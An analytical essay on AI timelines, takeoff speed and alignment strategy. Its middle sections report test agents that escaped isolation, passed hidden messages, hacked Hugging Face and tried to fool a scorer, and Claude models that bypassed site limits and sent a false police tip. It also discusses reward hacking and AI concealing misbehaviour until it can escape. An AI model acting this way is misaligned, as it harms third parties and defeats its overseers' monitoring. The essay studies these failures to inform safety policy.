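The human start must also be worth more than the work it displaces, such as research on existing AI systems. Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter on the essay, agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. A flawed start might also do harm if AI systems entrench its mistakes.

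### How much an unfinished agenda would have to be worth

On the shorter forecast in the earlier example, the quick agenda was worth 3.8 points of risk and the slow one 1.9. That forecast gives a 60% chance that AI arrives in two years, so each point of risk that the unfinished slow agenda removes in that case adds 0.6 to its total. To close the 1.9-point gap, it must remove 1.9 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.2 points, which is almost a third of the 10 points it would remove after 20 years.

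Nesov does not estimate this number. If Charbel-Raphaël's tenfold reduction applied to the 10 points, the unfinished agenda would be worth 1 point in the two-year case, and the slow agenda's total would rise to only 2.5, well short of 3.8. The threshold would fall to about 2.1 points if AI also added the same amount to the slow agenda in the seven-year case. But if AI could extend the quick agenda too, the slow one would need an extra point for every point the quick one gained in the two-year case.

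If a capable, trustworthy AI would complete the slow agenda and so remove the full 10 points, the plan would have to succeed about a third of the time to be worth 3.2 points. It depends on at least three conditions: AI can do the work, people can rely on the results, and somebody gives it enough computing power. If each has an independent 70% chance, all three hold 34% of the time, which is just enough. At 60% each, all three hold only 22% of the time, and the quick agenda is worth more. Even 70% would be too low if AI would have developed much of the theory without the human start, because that part of the benefit would not come from the human work.

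*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) tested a simpler version of the task of extending unclear work. It gave seven models only the main finding of each of four alignment papers and asked them to propose the missing experiments, with up to 64 proposals each. One of the seven, Claude Opus 4.8, also judged which proposals matched the hidden experiments. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden claims of one paper but only two of seven from another. Five of those seven concerned a single training technique, and revealing the first of them did not make the models much more likely to find the rest. This is a bad sign for Nesov's argument, which depends on partial work pointing AI in the right direction.

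This evidence is weak, though. Four papers is a small sample, and one reader suspected that better prompts would have gotten more from the models. A model could also have proposed good experiments that the human authors had not thought of. On the other hand, these papers began with a clear result, whereas an unfinished theory of agents may not even have a clear question.

Results on abstract reasoning are more encouraging. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models handle questions that experiments cannot settle. Most of the score depends on how closely a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments, on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, match those of experts. The rest covers logical consistency and decision theory. The best model scored 73.6, against an estimated practical ceiling of about 91, and scores have risen steadily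 since late 2024. One model answered 98% of the decision-theory questions correctly, though these are multiple-choice questions with known answers. The index does not yet measure how well models construct their own arguments, so a model could score very well and still be unable to develop a new theory.

The agendas that stand to gain most from Nesov's plan are also among the hardest to check, which makes their results harder to trust. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) distinguishes empirical alignment research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research, where the best test people have is often to think about the answer. Its author is more optimistic about checking the empirical kind. When Anthropic recently tested AI agents as alignment researchers, it chose problems such as deception partly because benchmarks could measure success.

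An honest AI could still mislead people. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that if developers train AI to produce research that human judges approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones those judges miss. AI systems built from the same data may also make the same mistakes, so their agreement would prove little. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks that people judge badly. Following an existing human agenda would leave less for the AI to decide, but this would help only if people had chosen a good direction. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. AI systems directed to develop that theory might have produced a lot of careful work on something that does not exist.

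*Training AI to do alignment research* proposes to train AI on questions that people can grade, and to reward it for good habits such as changing its mind when the evidence changes. Developers could test its ability by withholding everything published after 2020 and seeing whether it rediscovers later results. The author admits that the plan fails if the AI is seriously misaligned to begin with. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) suggests that the first AIs to do this research need not be perfect, because if they are good enough, they could make their successors wiser and better aligned. Its author is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but unsure how hard it would be to make the first AIs good enough.

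Both proposals require people to rule out scheming first, which is a main aim of the quick agenda. The two agendas therefore partly complement each other, and the example exaggerates the conflict by making them compete. If nobody does the quick work, there may be no trustworthy AI to complete the unfinished theory.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* offers another reason to continue foundational work even if timelines are short. Wentworth expects to hand some of that work to AI, but thinks progress will still depend on people who understand the subject well enough to tell real advances from plausible nonsense. On that view, two years of theoretical work are useful partly because they train the people who will judge the AI's work. This might be the best case for the slow agenda, since it holds even if AI makes little use of the theory.

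### If later AI works differently

Research on today's models may not apply to the first dangerous ones. Daniel Paleka replied to Wentworth that timelines matter for this reason, because they are closely related to whether those models will resemble current ones. Paleka thought that only one insight from Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers had a chance of carrying over to systems not built on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Wentworth agreed that the design of future AI is highly relevant to research, but said that researchers should study directly what that design will be rather than infer it from a date. Adam Jermyn replied that the date provides additional information about the design. If the world lost the ability to make chips, for instance, AGI would take longer, and researchers would have more time to invent a different design.

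Jermyn's point is a good reason not to ignore timelines, but it does not always favour quick agendas. Suppose that a new design appeared within seven years and halved the value of the quick agenda in the seven-year case, from 4 points to 2. On the shorter forecast, the quick agenda's total would fall from 3.8 to 3.2, and the unfinished slow agenda would need to be worth only about 2.2 points in the two-year case to match it. Some researchers, including Steven Byrnes, expect AGI to require a new paradigm. A slow agenda gains from a new design only if it does not depend on the current one. A detailed account of how transformers represent goals, produced over ten years, could lose its value in the same way as a monitor built for today's models.

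### Careers, funding and policy

Timelines matter to many other decisions, even if they barely matter to the choice between research agendas. Wentworth limited his claim to alignment research and accepted that recruitment and training depend on dates up to about five years away. One commenter went further, arguing that basic scientific ideas tend to come early in the history of a technology and engineering contributions late. The principles of aerodynamics were decades old when the Wright brothers began to build aircraft. On this view, someone who expects AGI within ten years should not start a research career that will produce nothing for five, and someone who expects it within five should move towards engineering. This can be sound advice for an individual even if the field as a whole still needs theorists.

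Zach Stein-Perlman warned in the same discussion that readers would take "timelines barely matter to alignment research" to mean "timelines barely matter", although people who work on policy find them useful. Wentworth asked for examples of decisions that timelines help with, and Byrnes pointed to a debate about very expensive projects, such as buying up advanced chips. Wentworth replied that manufacturers would raise prices within months and increase production within about two years, and that new companies would enter the market within about five. Such a purchase makes sense only if AGI is close, so whether AGI is 30 or 100 years away doesn't affect this decision either.

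Timelines matter more to some decisions outside research. Forethought points out that supporting candidates for junior political office is more valuable if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the candidates will have had time to reach more powerful positions. The same is true of building a community of AI safety researchers in China. Donors and political organisers therefore have reason to care about differences in timelines that Wentworth would tell a researcher to ignore.

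Even in policy, some plans hardly depend on timelines. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite halt to frontier AI development, argues that most changes in forecasts should not affect a strong plan. The author would campaign for a pause on almost any timeline, but accepts that other policies are more sensitive to timelines and that a careful forecast can be worth making.

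## The case that a slow takeoff gives room for oversight

Many people who worry about AI hope for a slow takeoff. OpenAI expressed the common view in its 2023 strategy statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*: "We think a slower takeoff is easier to make safe." Several mechanisms could make this true. Each depends on its own premise, so some could work while others fail.

### How extra time could help

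Weaker AI systems may fail in the same ways as stronger ones, but earlier and with less harm. About ten years ago, an AI agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites this as an early case of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. More recently, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a flaw in the test system, used the flaw to copy the original program and received a high reward. The early case could have prepared people for the later one. But weaker systems would give no warning if a more capable successor had a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it.

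A slow takeoff also gives developers time for trial and error. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it wanted to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations by releasing successively stronger systems and learning from each. How well this works depends on the interval between systems. Suppose developers need six months to find and fix the cause of a failure. If a much better model appears once a year, they can repair each model before they build the next. If one appears every two months, they will have built three more with the same fault before they can fix it. The main objection is that developers usually judge a repair by whether the bad behaviour comes back, so they may remove the symptom and leave the cause.

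A related hope is that each generation of AI can help align the next. The 2023 essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gave the example of using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. Something like this has since happened. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that, for the first time, other models had played a significant role in supervising a model's training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This method depends more on small steps between generations than on calendar time, so it could work in a continuous one-year takeoff but fail in a five-year takeoff with a large jump in the middle. It also requires people to judge whether the AI's help is any good, and one commenter on the essay doubted they could do so once AI was smarter than they were.

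An AI failure that serves as a warning shot could persuade governments and companies to act, but first somebody has to notice it and make it public. People then have to see it as a sign of a larger danger rather than an ordinary software fault, and those with the power to act have to do so before a much more capable system exists. Companies that fear falling behind have a reason to fix only that fault and carry on.

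Institutions would also have more time to adapt. OpenAI hoped that a gradual transition would let people experience AI's benefits and drawbacks, adjust the economy, pass regulations and work out what they want while the stakes are still low. Legislators tend to respond to events and then need time to draft, approve and enforce new rules, so the most useful period for them comes after very powerful AI is in use but before AGI. A slow takeoff might still be too fast for this. It also gives more developers time to build powerful models, which the essay concedes is a disadvantage, and it gives companies and armies time to become dependent on AI that they would later find hard to give up.

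Finally, more people and money would go into safety as the danger became clearer, including from companies whose customers had noticed misbehaving products. But spending on capabilities would grow too. If safety spending tripled while capabilities spending quadrupled, the ratio of safety to capabilities spending would fall by a quarter. OpenAI said in 2023 that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise, which a slow takeoff does not guarantee.

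### OpenAI's case for starting early

These are reasons to want a slow takeoff, but not reasons to build AGI soon. OpenAI made that further claim in 2023. The full text of its statement, which a LessWrong user posted as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, calls short timelines with a slow takeoff "the safest quadrant" of Altman's grid. The stated reasons are that developers could coordinate more easily and that there would be less of an overhang. The 2023 essay, whose authors did not work at OpenAI and did not fully accept the conclusion, sets out the argument in four steps:

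1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with jumps, for the reasons above.
2. Such a takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Only a few companies, all of them Western in 2023, were at the frontier, and most of them took the risks seriously. Training also needed so much computing power that outsiders could tell who was doing it. In addition, the stock of unused computing power was probably smaller than it would be later, especially if a government banned large training runs for a while.
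3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments can respond to something they have seen.
4. People could get through such a takeoff safely. If tests revealed dangerous abilities, the leading companies would slow down together, and they could use the time to solve alignment with help from AI or to agree on a longer delay. Language models may also be unusually easy to align, because they learn a great deal about human values from human writing.

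The essay accepts that a long wait followed by a slow takeoff would be safer still, if anyone could arrange it. Its claim concerns a trade in which developers give up months before takeoff to get extra months during it. The trade can be written as follows:

net benefit of starting early = v × g − l

Here l is the number of months lost before takeoff, g is the number gained during takeoff, and v is how many ordinary months one month of takeoff is worth. A commenter on the essay guessed that a pause would add six months before takeoff but remove three during it, because chips would improve during the pause but algorithms would not. Racing ahead would do the reverse, so l is 6 and g is 3, and there is a net benefit if v is more than 2. Another commenter thought v was about 10 for alignment research, which had seemed almost stuck before GPT-3.5. The net benefit would then be 24 ordinary months.

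These figures are guesses, and g matters as much as v. Even if v is 10, the benefit disappears if racing ahead adds less than 0.6 of a month (about 18 days) to takeoff. Nobody has measured g, and some people doubt that companies can change it much. One commenter argued that the speed of takeoff depends mostly on the technology, and that companies can mainly make AGI come sooner. If so, racing ahead would shorten the time before takeoff and barely lengthen takeoff itself.

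Another commenter tried to account for both possibilities with two hypothetical worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and acceleration by companies lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without it. Almost all of this difference comes from the assumed 45-point gain in the second world, which critics dispute.

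The argument about overhang also depends on why AGI is late. A ban can leave a stock of idle chips, but if developers keep working and AGI is late because the problem is hard, they use new chips as they appear and no such stock builds up. In that case, an early AGI may leave more room for a jump than a late one. Suppose the first AGI uses a thousandth of the computing power its developers could eventually afford. They could then multiply its resources a thousandfold just by spending more. If AGI instead arrived when training already used most of the world's AI chips, they could add computing power only as fast as factories made new chips.

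It also matters which part of the path slows down. A year spent on chatbots too weak to do much harm teaches people less about dangerous AI than a year spent just below the level at which AI could escape human control. Developers who use up spare computing power early might lengthen the harmless part of the path and leave the last part as short as before. OpenAI's own statement supports this worry, since the company expected that even a transition that began slowly would probably happen "pretty quickly in the final stages".

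The fourth step requires companies to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI's position to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A company that profits from moving quickly has an interest in believing that caution can wait. One commenter on the 2023 essay reported that people who heard the argument tended to suspect such motivated reasoning, and expected governments to do the same. The argument could still be right, but the promise of later caution needs evidence.

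### What chip supply implies for the overhang

Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The research group's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates how much work AI agents could do on all the chips sold to date. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are much better at running agents, though Epoch AI expects the pace to slow.

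These figures support the narrow claim that a long ban on large training runs would build up an overhang if factories kept producing chips. If the stock of computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year, it would be about 6 times larger after two years and more than 200 times larger after six. In the example from the first section, superintelligence needed a little over three times as much computing power as the first transformative AI. At this rate, a pause of about sixteen months would supply the difference. A company could also run more AI researchers when work resumed, and their number might grow faster than the supply of chips for training.

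The estimates would be too high if a ban reduced demand for chips, because manufacturers would build fewer. They also cover the whole supply of chips, not only idle ones. Companies could use the new chips to run existing models for customers during a pause and still switch them to training afterward.

There is weaker support for the broader claim that starting early makes takeoff slower. The fall from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth is roughly what one would expect if developers had used up some easy gains, but the supply still more than doubles each year, so they are not close to exhausting the room for growth. OpenAI trained Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas. Demand for AI is also a large part of why manufacturers make so many AI chips, so racing ahead uses up one overhang while funding more computing power that takeoff could use. The essay largely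 leaves this effect out. A commenter pointed out that it treats hardware progress as fixed, when governments might find chip factories easier to restrain than software because chip production depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries. A pause that also limited chip production would create a much smaller overhang.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task, with fewer safeguards than its public products. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

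In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and looked for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, hoping to make a false solution look genuine. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment. The attack could not have helped them anyway, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to fool. In every case the investigators saw, agents that considered tampering with their own records wanted to trick the scorer, not to deceive people.

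The break-in fits the definition of a warning shot, and OpenAI called it one. Agents gained control of Hugging Face servers and took some private data, but people cut off their access and repaired the damage. It was also clearly a weaker version of a feared failure, since the agents worked together, got round their restrictions and did harm that nobody had asked for. They were trying to pass a test, not to gain power, but a more capable system could do far more damage with the same motive.

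Warning signs appeared two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, and later that month an internal team saw such messages, along with forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27 and that staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. In early July the agents overloaded a shared system. The security team rebuilt it, which unintentionally erased the messages, and testing resumed. The leaders who handled that problem did not know about the message board or what it meant. By July 8 the agents had made another message board, and on July 11 they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, after they had also broken into OpenAI's own research systems.

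So weaker failures did come first, as the argument assumes, and people had the time that a slow takeoff is supposed to provide, but they did not use it. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in, but no such system was running on these tests. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve the system. Even so, the company already had a method that might well have worked and had not applied it to these tests, and a longer takeoff would not by itself have corrected that.

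The break-in had these effects:

- OpenAI made reasoning monitors compulsory for all tests and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, can use tools. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise should pause the work.
- It paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer.
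- It began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, its main safety document, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports.
- It trained Astra to respect restrictions more reliably. In a test modelled on the incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models, too, had hacked real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new tool that blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen and alerts a person.
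- Members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. As Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports, it would let the government restrict or shut down risky models. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing in September.

Other things stayed much as they were:

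- The pause was short. OpenAI restarted its large run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, less than eight weeks after the attack.
- Congress passed no major law. Semafor called the first bill to pause AI development "largely symbolic".
- The law on who pays for such damage remained unclear, as Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found in October. A private group has sued OpenAI for an order to keep its agents out of other people's systems, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit.
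- Outside investigators still needed the company's permission. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the quality of its safeguards, and could remove confidential details from the report.

OpenAI made substantial internal changes, partly because of the break-in and partly because it had concluded that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. It described the new rules as part of a wider tightening of standards. Astra's perfect score is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about other kinds of failure, because OpenAI wrote the test after studying this failure and trained Astra partly to avoid this kind of behaviour. The company warns that future incidents may not resemble this one.

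The episode also partly answers Astral Codex Ten's comparison with ExxonMobil. OpenAI did slow down to its own disadvantage, as it had said it would if the risks grew. But its pause in training models intended for release lasted only two weeks. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally thought the company had reached AGI. If that is right, the pause came at about the time when, according to the 2023 argument, each month is most valuable.

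An incident can convince people that a danger exists without getting them to agree on a response. Politicians reacted quickly but disagreed. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators split over whether slowing AI would hand the lead to China. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House worked privately with companies on safety measures, an approach lawmakers criticised as "ad-hoc".

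Warning shots also depend on disclosure. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They said this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong version of the report, suggested that the law should require companies to submit to an investigation after any sufficiently serious incident and to give investigators the kind of access that US air-crash investigators have.

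### Anthropic's October disclosure

On October 9, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. The models had submitted forms they should not have, bypassed limits on access to public data and exploited simple software flaws. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. One model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Another submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

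Anthropic judged these cases less severe than earlier ones, but they brought a faster response from the federal government:

- The White House introduced a requirement for AI companies to report incidents, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, revealed on the day of Anthropic's disclosure. Gold describes the directive as the first "action" of a federal task force.
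- Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports.

The disclosure changed less in other respects. Anthropic's measure restricts how it tests models but not how quickly it develops them. If companies must report incidents, the government learns about failures after they happen, but a company can still train a stronger model in the meantime. Reporting also cannot help with failures a company has not noticed. The police in Philadelphia, who received the false tip, called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

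Two incidents are too few to tell why the milder case produced the quicker federal order. Officials may have become more alarmed with each incident since July, which would support the case for a slow takeoff, because a series of warning shots takes time. Or they may have acted because government agencies were among the victims this time, in which case the response to a warning shot depends partly on whom it affects.

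The Hugging Face case gives a rough measure of how long one round of trial and error takes. About 15 weeks passed between the first stray message on May 12 and OpenAI's announcement of its new monitoring rules on August 26. A three-year takeoff would have room for about ten consecutive rounds of that length, and a six-month takeoff for only one. Rounds might get shorter as companies gain practice, or longer if later failures are harder to find and repair. Ten rounds are much more useful than one only if people can still respond after each failure.

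## Why takeoff might be fast or slow

The longer takeoff lasts, the more rounds of trial and error people get. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 blog debate about takeoff speed between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, as farming and industry did, with each invention making others possible. Yudkowsky thought a small group might build an AI that surpassed human ability in months or less.

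The dispute has since narrowed. Most of those involved now agree that progress will be very fast once AI is better than people at AI research. They disagree about whether AI will already have transformed the world by then.

### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Christiano argued in 2018 that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished version, and that a slightly worse version of AGI would change the world almost as much as AGI itself. If both are true, someone will build an AI with a large effect before anyone builds one with an enormous effect. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Christiano expects AI that makes the economy grow by 50% a year to come before AI that makes it grow by 100%, probably by years.

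Investors have a reason to fund weaker AIs first. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made huge profits in the meantime.

Most technologies have developed gradually. Early guns were in some ways worse than crossbows and improved over centuries. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also concludes that large jumps in technological progress are rare. Christiano considers nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

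Christiano thinks the best argument for a fast takeoff is the comparison with human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated recently in evolutionary terms, and their brains are similar, but only humans build power stations. If AI development has a similar gap, a slight improvement would turn a nearly useless AI into an immensely powerful one.

Christiano replies that evolution did not select for useful minds. It selects for the reproduction of individuals, while the ability to accumulate knowledge mainly helps groups, and it cannot favor a trait because it will be valuable many generations later. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's conclusion that the evolutionary example lacks the main thing that makes progress continuous, "optimization for performance". AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be much more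 useful than a real chimpanzee.

This reply could in principle be tested. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* asks whether other species lack even the beginnings of culture because an easy improvement happened not to evolve, or because those beginnings are of little use to an animal that is not already nearly human. In the first case, a few simple changes should make chimpanzees much better at accumulating knowledge. Otherwise the jump comes from the nature of minds, and AI developers could run into it too.

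Another argument for a fast takeoff is that AI lacks some key ingredient and will improve suddenly when somebody finds it. Christiano answers that this has seldom happened with other technologies, and that progress in AI has depended relatively little on single insights. One candidate is universality, the ability to learn anything given enough time. Christiano expects developers to reach it early, because they would accept a slower and more expensive system to get something so valuable. The first universal AIs would then be weak. Similarly, AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before AI that is excellent at it.

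### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky answered these arguments point by point in 2021, and the two then debated them. Yudkowsky accepted that every breakthrough has precursors, but denied that their effects are proportional to how close they come to the breakthrough. He argued that nobody ran a digital currency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions, and that chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain but far less than a tenth of humans' impact.

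Yudkowsky's favourite comparison for AI self-improvement is a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. The reaction dies out if each generation is 0.999 times the size of the last, and grows if it is 1.001 times the size. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons would become about 45 in the first case and about 22 billion in the second. An AI that is almost good enough to sustain its own improvement might likewise achieve very little.

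Yudkowsky argued that natural selection for chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals produced brains that could later do nuclear physics, after fairly few genetic changes. In his view, it does not matter which abilities were selected for. For some possible minds, a small change in design brings mastery of many new subjects, and AI developers may come across such a change.

A smooth rise in ability can also cause a sudden change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave well until it could hide everything, and people watching it might see nothing wrong before it began to misbehave.

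Yudkowsky doubted that weaker AI would show up in economic growth, because law and bureaucracy hold back most industries more than a lack of intelligence does. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer. He expected growth of about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, without economic output first doubling in four years.

Christiano replied that the feedback loop must start slowly. At some point AI will make the whole field progress twice as fast. The pace might double again after another six months, and again three months after that. If some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an AI from years earlier could have done it in a month, so the explosion would have started with the earlier one. But Christiano thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and later changed their minds.

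They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky saw it as a break in the trend. Christiano thought progress jumped because a large company had entered a field previously led by individual programmers. He said this could not happen in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars and found the easy improvements.

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would settle their disagreement. Christiano predicted that gradually better coding assistants would greatly speed up programming before AI became capable of taking over. That has happened, since AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it. But this is only modest evidence for Christiano's view, because Yudkowsky had said that neither stagnation nor a great leap in coding tools would surprise him much.

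A later argument for the slow view uses revenue. It assumes that a fast takeoff could begin when AI's annual revenue was anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. Once revenue passes $10 billion without a fast takeoff, three of those ranges are ruled out, and the fast view has lost half of its probability. Neither side has been certain. In one forum discussion, Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff at 70% and Kokotajlo put it at 30%.

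### Byrnes's simple core of intelligence

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI modelled on the brain might behave, made a case for fast takeoff that does not depend on AI improving itself. He believes that large language models will never become superintelligent, and that someone will eventually discover a different learning algorithm, similar to the brain's. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similarly structured repeating units, and the instructions for building it have to fit in a small genome. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah.

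Once this new kind of AI does anything impressive, Byrnes expects that reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research and no more than about two calendar years. A single training run might even produce the first impressive results and reach superintelligence in the same week. Byrnes contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario where takeoff is also fast but the same step takes millions of person-years. The new AI would also need very little computing power, perhaps no more than one gaming graphics card provides.

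There would be little in between because Byrnes's AI would learn differently from language models. These imitate human writing, which makes them useful long before they match human experts. Byrnes's AI would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Most of the effort would go into reaching human level, and only a little more would take it far beyond. Before reaching human level, it would be worse than language models at everything it could do, so it would attract little money or attention. Byrnes adds that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff must name a bottleneck that takes years to remove but still lets the unfinished AI do impressive things.

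One commenter expects takeoff to last from six months to a few years, because early versions of the new algorithm might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and closing that gap would take time. The commenter predicted that someone with a large data centre would use a less efficient version to automate much of AI research long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter also argued that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. The essentials of a modern language model might fit in thirty pages, but they took years of research to work out.

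The history of Go programs supports the commenter's view more than Byrnes's. Programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability, and methods that drew on human games and rules of thumb got quite close to human level. The commenter estimated that going from a skilled player to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. Byrnes compared language models to the older Go programs and the new algorithm to AlphaGo. The commenter pointed out that, if this comparison holds, language models would automate a lot of human work first, and the new AI would then need vast computing power and a year or two to overtake people.

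Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains in small steps, each of which must be useful, so an incomplete version of the brain's algorithm should partly work. The reply was that engineers who copy a finished design do not repeat the steps that led to it. Inventors developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

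Byrnes's 2025 expectation that language models would remain aids to researchers, like a search engine or a code editor, has not held up well. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. Language models may still never reach superintelligence, but the new algorithm, if there is one, is now likelier to appear in a world that AI has already changed. Byrnes doubts that this would help, because a superintelligence could outcompete all the weaker systems.

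Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away, so his view combines a long timeline with a fast takeoff. If he is right, alignment researchers should study brain-like AI now, while it still seems irrelevant, because they will have almost no time to experiment on it later.

### The feedback loop

The other main route to a fast takeoff is the intelligence explosion. In its simplest form it needs no new chips:

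1. A developer runs many copies of an AI on its existing chips and has them do AI research.
2. They find better algorithms, training data and training methods.
3. These improvements make the next AI more capable, cheaper to run, or both, so the same chips can run more and better AI researchers.
4. The enlarged workforce looks for the next improvements.

The automated workforce could be very large from the start. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI reaches expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. The paper's authors include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic.

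A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because the easy discoveries come first. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, and slows down if it takes more.

Researchers express this with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. The loop accelerates if r is greater than 1 and fades if r is less than 1. The table shows an invented case in which 1,000 AI researchers take a year for the first doubling, and twice as many researchers always do twice as much work.

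| Doubling | AI researchers at the start | Work needed if r = 2 (researcher-years) | Time | Work needed if r = 0.5 (researcher-years) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1,000 | 12 months | 1,000 | 12 months |
| 2nd | 2,000 | 1,410 | 8.5 months | 4,000 | 24 months |
| 3rd | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6 months | 16,000 | 48 months |
| 4th | 8,000 | 2,830 | 4.2 months | 64,000 | 96 months |

The four doublings take about two and a half years if r is 2, and 15 years if r is 0.5. If r is exactly 1, each doubling takes 12 months. (For simplicity, the table ignores growth in the workforce during each doubling.)

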